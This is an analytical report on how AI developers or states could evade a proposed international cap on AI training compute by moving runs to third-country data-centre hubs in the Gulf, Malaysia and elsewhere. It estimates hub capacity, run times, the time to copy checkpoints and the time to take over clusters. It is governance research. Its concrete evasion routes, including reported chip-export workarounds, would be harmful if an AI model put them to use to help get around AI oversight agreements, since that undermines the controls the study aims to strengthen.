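# Third-country compute hubs and the evasion of an international cap or pause on AI training

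## What is a training cap, and how could training escape it?

An international cap on AI training is a proposed agreement under which states would forbid anyone in their territory from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. Supporters expect that models trained with more computation will be more capable and, past some point that nobody can yet locate, too dangerous to build. The most detailed draft begins with the United States and China, where most of the leading models are developed. Other states, chiefly in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, are building very large data centres, mostly for foreign customers. If the United States and China stopped large training runs and those states did not, developers could move their runs there.

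### The basic terms

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which many chips adjust over days to months during a run. Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training builds a general model from a large amount of text and other data. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then adapts that model for particular uses, such as following instructions or working through a problem at length. During training, developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. Training can resume from a checkpoint on other machines, including machines in another country.

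Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It doesn't depend on the run's speed, so a thousand chips running for a hundred days use the same amount of compute as ten thousand running for ten days. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, which makes large differences look small. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times 10^24 FLOP.

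A cap forbids any training run that uses more than a stated amount of compute. It applies to each run separately, so developers can do any number of smaller runs. A pause halts a whole class of training for a time. A cap set far below the compute developers already use is, in practice, a pause on frontier training.

A party is a state bound by the agreement, and a third country is any state outside it. A compute hub is a state that hosts far more AI computing capacity than its own developers use.

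### Where the most detailed draft sets its limits

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, published its draft agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft would leave training below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and ban training above 10^24 FLOP.

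The agreement sets a separate, lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, according to MIRI's *Summary*. A stricter cap makes sense here because anyone who starts from an existing model does not need to repeat the pre-training.

The draft also limits hardware. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Owners of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move it into a facility under international monitoring, a much stricter requirement than registering it in place. MIRI estimates that 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and compares the cluster to one at a well-funded university lab.

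An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in a common 16-bit number format, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that. At this rate, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^23 in about six months, but need about five years to reach 10^24. The hardware rule therefore exempts small clusters because they are too slow to pre-train a model above the ban's threshold, though a patient owner could still use one to break the post-training limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 in about seven hours and 10^26 in about a month.

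The ceiling is low compared with existing models. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both would exceed it. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The ban therefore begins at less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. It is harder to say how far the newest training runs exceed the ceiling, because developers often do not publish the figures and outsiders have confident estimates for only some models.

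The ceiling is deliberately low because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody knows at what scale training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They think setting the threshold too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. They add that better algorithms and data keep raising what a developer can get from a fixed amount of compute, so a model trained at 10^24 FLOP when an agreement takes effect might be far more capable than one trained at that scale in 2025.

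A cap as low as 10^24 FLOP is easy to evade because, at the rate used above, about 320 H100s could reach it in three months, and a great many places outside the agreement could host that many. Few sites could reach 10^27, so a cap there would be harder to break, but it would also permit nearly everything that worries the people who want a cap. "Restricted training abroad" can therefore mean anything from a run on a few hundred rented chips to one larger than any the parties had carried out themselves, and the danger differs greatly between the two.

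### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are a long way from such a text. The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, the first to take place within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites the Chinese commerce ministry. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the meeting produced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet next by November, and a channel for the governments to tell each other about serious incidents, though Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

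Neither result limits training, and Trump did not want a limit. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, in a post quoted by Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He has also said he opposes any rule that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. One report, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, points the other way. It relays a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both want regulations. Mint gives no detail of what those might be, so the report is weak evidence that either leader wants a compute limit.

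The outcome of the exchange due by November is only partly clear. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and lead American official in these talks, said the dialogue was for sharing methods of testing models and setting up the alert channel, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent described an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer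 coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions no limit on training.

The officials' session was a separate event. The two sides had set it for the 27th, apparently of November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report that is the only source for that date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still described the session as due that month. It remains unconfirmed whether the session took place or what came of it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), on a German investor site, lists AI regulation among the topics, citing a South China Morning Post report.

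The White House has focused on how companies supervise their models. On 3 December, officials and the signatories of its AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, met and set dates for hiring outside auditors and putting internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones CNA reports do not include a cap on compute.

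MIRI outlines how two wary governments might work up to a cap. They first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. Next they open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They negotiate verifiable limits only after that. The incident channel of September resembles part of the second stage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks it may also be close to the most that relations allow for now. In his view, China is near enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement to hold back hard to sell.

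On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The restriction is unilateral, and Beijing objected to it. American officials evidently already regard rented computing in third countries as a way around their controls.

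### Three routes out of a cap

Even if the parties agreed to a cap, restricted training could end up in a third country in three ways, which differ in who wants the model.

A developer with staff, money and perhaps a checkpoint from a run that the cap interrupted could rent chips in a third-country hub, copy any checkpoint across and continue training there. Most of its engineers could stay at home and work over the network. In MIRI's summary of the agreement, each party promises not to conduct training above the threshold and not to permit it "within its jurisdiction", so whether the move is a breach depends on how far jurisdiction extends. If it stops at the border, an American or Chinese developer training in a third country has not broken the agreement, but if it follows the company abroad, the run is illegal wherever the chips are. Even on the narrow reading, the developer would have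 trouble hiding the run from its home government, because employees may talk, investors read its accounts, and it must eventually sell something. The home government would probably know, but it might not act while its own companies were asking why foreign ones should have the business.

A party government might also cheat by placing a secret programme of its own abroad, because it suspects that the other side may be doing the same. MIRI's draft puts American and Chinese inspectors on site during monitored runs and lets a party demand short-notice inspections of covered facilities, but these arrangements bind only the states that have signed. A third country that has not signed has no obligation to admit inspectors, which would make it attractive to a government hiding a programme. Such a programme would need no customers, so no product would reveal it. It could also use distributed training,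 in which networked chips at several separate sites train one model, so that no single building looks large enough to do so. The draft would also restrict research into distributed training. The other party would have to rely largely on its intelligence services to find a hidden programme.

Or the host state might train a model for itself. It has signed nothing and so violates nothing. Its difficulty is practical: many of the chips on its soil belong to foreign companies or serve them under contract, and the people who know how to run a frontier training job mostly work for somebody else. A government in this position need not decide at once. It can keep the ability to build the restricted technology within reach without building it, which students of nuclear policy call hedging. The quantity to watch is then the breakout time, counted from the decision to break or bypass a limit to the completion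 of the forbidden thing, here a training run above the cap. Until that decision the data centres would be serving ordinary customers, and an inspector who walked through them would find nothing wrong. (MIRI's draft allows its parties to put pressure on states that stay outside, up to the use of force.)

The routes can overlap. A host that accepts a foreign developer's training run gains trained operators and perhaps a copy of the weights, so it needs less help with the next run.

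### Why a low leakage rate may not reassure

Leakage is restricted training that takes place in a third country because the agreement forbids it among the parties. The leakage rate compares it with what the agreement achieved:

leakage rate = extra restricted training outside ÷ restricted training given up inside

Climate economists use the same ratio for factories that move to countries without a carbon price. Suppose the cap leads its parties to forgo 10^27 FLOP of training and leads hubs to host an additional 10^26 FLOP. The rate is 10^26 ÷ 10^27, or 10%. Global restricted training has fallen by 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which would count as a success by the standards of most regulation.

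Leakage includes only training that happens outside the agreement because of the agreement. If a third country was going to train a large model anyway, that run is not leakage, though it is just as dangerous as one that moved. AI can therefore advance steadily outside the agreement even when the leakage rate is zero, so anyone who reports the rate should also report the training that was already under way there.

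A worse problem is that the leakage rate measures total compute. A total is the right measure for some harms. When companies shift profits to a tax haven, for example, an agreement that stops nine-tenths of the shifting recovers nine-tenths of the lost revenue. But if a cap is meant to prevent one dangerous model, the size of each run matters too. The 10^26 FLOP in the example could be fifty runs of 2 × 10^24, each about half the size of DeepSeek-R1's, or one run more than twenty times the size of DeepSeek-R1's. The leakage rate is 10% either way. If the dangerous model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, only the single large run could produce it and defeat the cap's purpose.

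Nobody knows where the danger point lies, so this illustration assumes that it is between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, with an equal chance of falling in each of the three tenfold steps. It also assumes that the parties would have used the 10^27 FLOP they gave up for a single run. Without a cap, that run passes the danger point with probability two-thirds. With the cap, and with the leaked 10^26 FLOP concentrated in one run abroad, the probability is one-third. The cap therefore cuts training by 90% but risk by only half. If the hubs had been unable to host any run above 10^25 FLOP, the same leaked total would have posed no risk under these assumptions. A different range would change the fractions, but whenever risk depends on the order of magnitude of the largest run, making that run ten times smaller removes only the risk from one tenfold step.

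For the danger that MIRI's team has in mind, the first question about a hub is how large a single training run it could support. Total compute abroad also matters, because developers learn how to train large models by running many smaller experiments, and because several runs near the danger point give several chances of passing it. For a more diffuse harm, such as the loss of jobs to automation, total compute might be the better guide.

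Better algorithms and data lower the compute needed for a given capability, so the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model falls while the agreement is in force. If the requirement halved every year, a run a tenth of the size initially needed would be large enough after about three years and four months. The draft restricts research into more efficient training partly for this reason, but the restriction would not bind third countries.

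A cap that some developers escape can still be worth having for the delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would likely gain a couple of years before the next closest actor did. They offer these estimates as a reason to extend the agreement to every country, and both delays are far shorter than the halt they seek, which might last decades. The estimates are probably too high if companies can move, because they appear to be based on how far behind other developers already were. A leading developer that took its staff and its checkpoint to a hub would have no gap to close.

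## How much restricted training could the hubs host?

Data centres already running in third countries could host training far above the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft. One site in Malaysia, if public estimates are right, could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about seven weeks. The largest hub sites hold only a few per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but an evader needs just one. The best-known projects in the Gulf matter less for now, because most of their capacity does not exist yet.

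### What is running and what is only announced

Most public figures for individual sites come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find a site through news and company announcements, study satellite images and permits, and then model its power, computing capacity and cost. For many sites, they therefore infer the number of chips from the power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the computers, and estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20–50%.

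The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for 5 GW of data centres near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 is building the first 1 GW, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. The opening phase of Stargate UAE is 200 MW. An analysis in The National describes everything beyond the first gigawatt as still only planned, and cites a report that the UAE is redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites.

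By late November 2026 no independent source had confirmed that the 200 MW phase was running, though a December start was plausible. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), updated on 23 November, lists no operating capacity. It gives 1 December as the likely start, but Epoch estimated that date from a November 2025 satellite image and the progress of a similar building in Ajman, another emirate, that was more than a year behind schedule. The more recent accounts come from people with a stake in the project. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that the UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that an executive at Khazna, which is building the site, said in August that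 both 100 MW buildings were enclosed and that customers would receive the capacity in 2026. In Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), officials put the first phase at 500 MW, which matches none of the other accounts.

In Saudi Arabia the main builder is Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. By October 2025 it had begun work on 100 MW sites in Riyadh and Dammam, and it planned to open both in early 2026 with a first batch of 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. It is unclear whether they opened on time. DataVolt, a private developer working with Humain, has broken ground on another 100 MW site at NEOM, on the north-western coast, and intends to use it entirely for customers abroad, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute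 from NEOM*. Humain aims for 1.9 GW by 2030, but in April 2026 the market-research firm Blackridge Research still classed that programme as "pre-development" in its *Top 5 New Data Center Projects Middle East 2026*.

Malaysia gets less attention than the Gulf but probably has more capacity running. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts one campus in the southern state of Johor at 473 MW and 584,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence is better for about half of that, because six buildings totalling 240 MW looked complete in January. Another four were nearly finished in April, and Epoch assumed that they would reach full capacity by October. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, and Microsoft are both spending billions on data centres in Johor, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, but Epoch does not know who owns the chips at Nusajaya.

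Import records alone would not be enough to determine how many chips Malaysia holds, because some appear to have left the country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats this gap as consistent with smuggling.

The available figures for India are for announced projects. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts three Indian projects totalling 5 GW, along with gigawatt-scale plans in South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks India fifth among countries competing for data centres and calculates that finishing projects a year sooner would lift it to second.

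Several smaller sites elsewhere are also large enough to matter. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data, lists one in Norway and one in Melbourne, each with roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* reports that developers in Johor have a further 8,542 MW of data centres in the pipeline. The Malaysian government gives AI projects priority over others for electricity and water.

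| Hub | Running | Under construction | Announced | Chip owner; operator or user | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (Abu Dhabi campus) | None confirmed | 200 MW (253,000 H100-equivalents), expected 1 Dec 2026 | 1 GW by Jan 2028; 5 GW in all, undated | Probably G42; Khazna builds, OpenAI uses | Epoch AI, Nov 2026; The National |
| Saudi Arabia | Some, amount unclear | 100 MW each at Riyadh, Dammam and NEOM when reported | 1.9 GW by 2030 | Humain; DataVolt at NEOM | RCR Wireless, Oct 2025; Semafor; Blackridge Research, Apr 2026 |
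| Malaysia (Nusajaya) | 473 MW (584,000), about half of it inferred | None listed at this site | 8,542 MW pipeline across Johor | Owner unknown; DayOne operates | Epoch AI, Oct 2026; TechRepublic |
| India | No figure | No figure | 5 GW | Not given | Europe 2031 |
| Norway | 42 MW (51,000) | None listed at this site | None listed | CoreWeave, a US cloud company; OpenAI may be the user | Globaia, Sept 2026 |
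| Australia (Melbourne) | 41 MW (46,000), estimated | None listed at this site | None listed | Firmus; user unknown | Globaia, Sept 2026 |
| South Korea, Canada, Brazil | No figure | No figure | 4 GW, 3.6 GW and 2.5 GW | Not given | Europe 2031 |

Announced capacity everywhere far exceeds capacity in operation, so estimates should discount it heavily. In mid-2026, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* tracked about 2.07 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips worldwide, of which just under 5% were in service. About 80% were only announced, with Humain's programme among the largest. The Middle East as a whole has about 1 GW of data centres of all kinds in operation, 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW in planning, according to EnterpriseAM.

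### The hubs' share of the world total

In early September, the 86 sites in Epoch's database held about 13.9 million H100-equivalents, according to Globaia's copy of the data. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that these sites made up 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, which implies a world total near 32 million. Nusajaya would then hold slightly under 2% of the total, and the first phase of Stargate UAE about 0.8%. In November, Epoch's range for its coverage was 30% to 78%, so Nusajaya's share could be from about 1% to a little over 3%.

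Estimates by country are rougher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had most of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had the second-largest share. Europe 2031 puts China at about 11% of world AI computing, measured by power, and projects that the countries outside the United States, China and Europe will reach a combined share of about 11% by the end of the decade.

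The Chinese figure comes from data on who owns chips, which may be in another country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A Microsoft chip in Johor counts as American in that data but is subject to Malaysian law. A cap would have to account for both ownership and location, because the host country controls the building and the owner answers to its home government.

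A few per cent of the world's computing power is a lot for one developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they used them to serve customers and run experiments as well as for large training runs. Stargate UAE alone would have about 2 million if it reaches its full gigawatt.

### On whose permission the chips are there

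Nvidia designs most of the chips in these hubs, and the United States controls their export. American rules require a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible, enforces the requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a state under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May, explained in Wise (2026), that the requirement applies to those companies wherever they operate.

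Under that practice, a Chinese company needed a licence to receive advanced chips in Malaysia, while an American or Malaysian company did not. The 16 November restriction extended the requirement to Malaysian companies.

The UAE has its own arrangement, under a BIS rule that took effect on 10 July: Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule moved the country into Country Group A:5, a category for close American partners. Membership would normally end the enforced licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted particular buyers:

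- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, with no end date. The exemption leaves out state-owned companies and government contractors.
- G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries and with no end date.

The exemption applies only when the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list, and separate American restrictions on end uses and end users still apply. The rule does not limit how many chips an approved buyer may receive or how much compute the buyer may use for a training run.

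To keep their status after 6 April, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies", a phrase BIS does not define, or apply for a new approval. June Park, a political economist whom EnterpriseAM interviewed, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring the companies. If the exemption lapsed, G42 would again need a licence for new chips, but the rule would not require it to give up those already installed.

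The exemption for government agencies may matter more than the April deadline to a host state that wants to train a model itself. An Emirati ministry could keep importing chips without a licence after G42 lost that right, but the ministry would have to be the actual user because the exemption does not cover contractors.

Saudi Arabia's position is weaker than the UAE's. In 2025 the United States allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips or their equivalent. The UAE has since gained a standing status in American regulations, according to EnterpriseAM, while Humain still depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

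### How long a restricted run would take

The time a training run needs follows from a short formula:

run time = training compute ÷ (chips × speed × share of speed achieved)

The quota of 35,000 GB300s is a useful example. Epoch counts the 18,400 GB300s in Melbourne as 46,488 H100-equivalents, so one GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s. At the 40% rate used earlier, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a GB300 about 10^15.

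Together, 35,000 chips perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 28,600 seconds, or eight hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times larger, takes 33 days. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would take about 32 hours.

The table below applies the same assumptions to larger sites. The number of chips in the second row would roughly fill the first 200 MW at Stargate UAE. G42, Oracle or the two together may be able to buy that many each year, judging by the reported agreements that Epoch cites.

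| Capacity | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 GB300s | 8 hours | 33 days | 165 days | 331 days |
| 100,000 GB300s | 3 hours | 12 days | 58 days | 116 days |
| Nusajaya, 584,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 hours | 5 days | 25 days | 50 days |
| Stargate UAE at 1 GW (planned), 2.02 million H100-equivalents | 21 minutes | 34 hours | 7 days | 14 days |

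"One chip" here means one graphics processor. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that joins two of these processors to a conventional one. If the American approvals counted modules, each buyer could have twice the capacity, and the times in the first row would halve. An inexperienced team might achieve 20% of the chips' top speed instead of 40%, which would double every figure in the table. At Nusajaya, if only the 240 MW that looked complete in January is working, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about ten days instead of five. The hubs could still exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP after any of these corrections.

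### The lower the cap, the more places can break it

The same formula gives the number of chips an evader would need. Suppose the evader wants to finish a run just above the cap in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The power figures below assume 2 kW per GB300, the ratio in Epoch's estimate for the first phase of Stargate UAE.

| Cap | GB300s needed | Power for the computers | Where such a run could take place |
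|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | 0.26 MW | Almost any country with a commercial data centre |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | 26 MW | Norway, Melbourne and Nusajaya; Stargate UAE once its first phase opens; Humain if it has installed its quota |
| 10^27 FLOP | 130,000 | 260 MW | Nusajaya, among the hub sites listed above |
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.3 million | 2.6 GW | No single site in the world |

The 90-day limit is arbitrary, and allowing longer training runs makes more sites usable. The first phase of Stargate UAE could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch ranks as the largest AI data centre by computing capacity, would need about 196 days to reach 10^28.

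Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 of these processors each, so two racks would be enough for a training run that reaches MIRI's ceiling. The hubs are therefore only a small part of the problem at that level. At a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the parties could probably name every foreign site they had to watch.

A lower cap doesn't necessarily mean a higher leakage rate, however, because it also makes the parties give up more training. Suppose the hubs could devote 500,000 H100-equivalents to restricted training. A high cap that stopped only the few largest runs might free 2 million H100-equivalents among the parties, and the leakage rate could reach 25%. A low cap might free 10 million. Even if small clusters added another 500,000 to the hubs' capacity, the rate could not exceed 10%. These quantities are invented, and the calculation assumes that every chip trains for the same time at the same efficiency,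 but a lower cap should still reduce the maximum leakage rate as long as the parties own most of the world's chips.

The lower rate would be little comfort, because the largest run abroad depends on the largest site that an evader can use, and that site is the same size under either cap. An evader could train a 10^27 FLOP model at Nusajaya in seven weeks whether the parties had set their limit at 10^24 or just below 10^27. The low cap adds many smaller runs in places that nobody is monitoring.

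### How much of this capacity is available

Most of the chips already have customers. Humain's chief executive told Semafor that in its first year the company had sold all the capacity at its existing data centres and at those it was building. A developer that arrived after a cap took effect would have to wait for a lease to end or pay the owner enough to break one. An existing tenant would find it much easier, because chips like the GB300 can both train and serve models. If OpenAI rented the first phase of Stargate UAE to answer users' queries, it could switch the same machines to a training run. It would lose considerable revenue, which is some deterrent, though perhaps a weak one for a developer that thought the next model was worth more.

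Some of the hubs' capacity would be of little use for a large training run. Humain and the American chipmaker Groq run what they call the world's largest AI inference hub, and Groq designed its chips for inference, which means using a finished model to answer queries.

The connections between chips are harder to assess from outside. Chips in a training run must exchange results constantly, so they need very fast links, whereas chips answering separate queries can mostly work alone. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed. Epoch usually treats buildings within about 10 km of one another as one data centre and cautions that they may not share a network. Nusajaya might therefore be several unconnected clusters belonging to different customers, in which case the times given above for the whole site are too short. But its eight newer buildings average about 69,000 H100-equivalents each,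 and a building of that size could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks if its chips were well connected.

The compute used in the largest training runs is also growing, by a factor of four to five a year according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If a leading developer uses 10^26 FLOP for its largest run one year and 5 × 10^26 the next, a hub with 35,000 GB300s would need 33 days to match the first run and 165 to match the second. By Epoch's measure, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 already has about two and a half times the capacity of Nusajaya. If construction goes to plan, Stargate UAE would have 2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, but at the recent pace the largest site would have more than 5 million by then.

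If governments adopted a cap in a few years and set it close to the frontier at that time, this growth would leave many of today's hubs too small to exceed it. It would not protect a cap fixed at 10^24 or 10^26, which existing sites can already exceed. Growth would also slow or stop among the parties once they agreed to hold back, so a hub that was a year behind when the cap took effect might catch up by continuing to build.

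## How fast could a halted run move abroad?

A developer could probably resume a halted run abroad within weeks if a suitable cluster were free there, and within about three months if another customer had to give one up. If the site had to be built first, it would usually take between eight months and two years. Copying the model takes hours, so the speed of the move depends largely on how long it takes to get chips. No one is known to have moved a halted frontier run abroad, and these times combine calculations, times from other projects and some plain estimates.

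### Copying the model and its data

A checkpoint for resuming training is several times larger than the finished model. To use a model, an operator needs only its weights, which often take two bytes each. To continue training, engineers also need a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to adjust it. These three numbers take four bytes each, which brings the total to about 14 bytes per weight. A model with one trillion weights (also called parameters) therefore has a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes (TB).

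copying time = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

Copying the 14 TB checkpoint over a connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) takes about three hours. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes, would occupy 120 TB at four bytes per token and take about 27 hours to copy. Training could start once the checkpoint and the first batch of data had arrived, because a run that used the whole set over 90 days would read only about 0.12 Gbit/s.

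The model size and connection speed are assumptions, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. A model ten times larger would take 31 hours to copy. Video takes up more space than text, and 1,000 TB of it would take about nine days to copy at the same speed, or less than one day at 100 Gbit/s.

Even a company with a poor internet connection could move its training data abroad in the time a flight takes, by carrying it on hard drives. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard drives holding 80 TB of training data. Their employer had decided that sending the data over the internet could take months. At 10 Gbit/s it would have taken 18 hours. A two-month transfer implies an average of about 0.12 Gbit/s, so the company must have expected a far slower connection than a large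 data centre would normally have. The story rests partly on unnamed people involved in the plans, and Malaysia's government was still checking it a week later, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

A government would therefore have very little time to stop a copy of the checkpoint from leaving the country. If it announced a halt in the morning, a developer could have the copy abroad by the afternoon, unless officials had already secured the machines that stored the checkpoint.

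### Renting a cluster or taking one over

The number of chips needed depends on the size of the run. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If these were Nvidia GB200s, their computing power would equal that of about 250,000 H100s, roughly the planned capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase or a little under half that of Nusajaya. A run just above MIRI's ceiling would need only two racks of GB200s.

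If suitable chips are available, the developer has to sign a contract, get access and test the machines. That might take days for a few hundred chips and several weeks for a large cluster, though these are estimates. The Chinese company in Huang and Lin's account had rented about 300 servers. Servers commonly hold eight chips each, which would make about 2,400 chips, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days if they were H100s. 100,000 chips are much less likely to be available at once, since operators such as Humain sell capacity before it opens.

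A larger run would therefore probably have to displace an existing user. The best recent example of a whole cluster changing users is Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic its entire capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, "within the month", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, quoted by Willison (2026), describes a slightly slower handover, with capacity at Colossus 1 and its newer neighbour, Colossus 2, building up during May and June. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, so the transfer went ahead, but the timing of one to two months comes from the companies' plans.

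That was an easy case, because the owner wanted to rent out the space and was training its own next model at Colossus 2. Anthropic also seems to have wanted much of the capacity for serving customers, since it raised their usage limits the same day (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). A company can start serving customers on a few racks while it waits for the rest, but a very large training run needs most of the cluster working together.

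Removing a tenant that wants to stay would take longer. Under the agreements in the SpaceX filing, for example, either side may end the deal on 90 days' notice, so an owner with a better offer could recover the chips in three months without breaking the contract. Other leases may run for years without such a clause, and the new customer would then have to buy out the old one. Taking over capacity before a tenant arrives is quicker. Huang and Lin also reported that in early 2025 a Beijing technology company took over a lease for 200 servers in Malaysia that the data centre had meant for an American cloud company.

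A developer that already rents a large cluster abroad avoids all this.

### Building a site

Construction times vary a great deal, partly because some builders start with an empty field and others with a factory.

| Site | Start of work | First large cluster | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 2024, in a closed factory | About 100,000 H100-equivalents after 122 days | 200,000 by February 2025 |
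| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025, beside an existing building | 278,000 after 8 months | 1.11 million after 15 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024, on cleared land | 127,000 after 16 months | 1.02 million after 29 months |
| Stargate UAE | June 2025, on cleared land | 253,000 expected after 18 months | 2.02 million projected after 31 months |

Colossus 1 holds the record for build speed, but its reported time of 122 days makes the build look faster than it was. xAI, now part of SpaceX, converted a closed Electrolux plant, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*, whereas Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) describe a cluster built "from scratch" in 122 days. That time also appears to cover only the first half of the machines, because Epoch AI puts the site at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and dates the second 100,000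 to February 2025.

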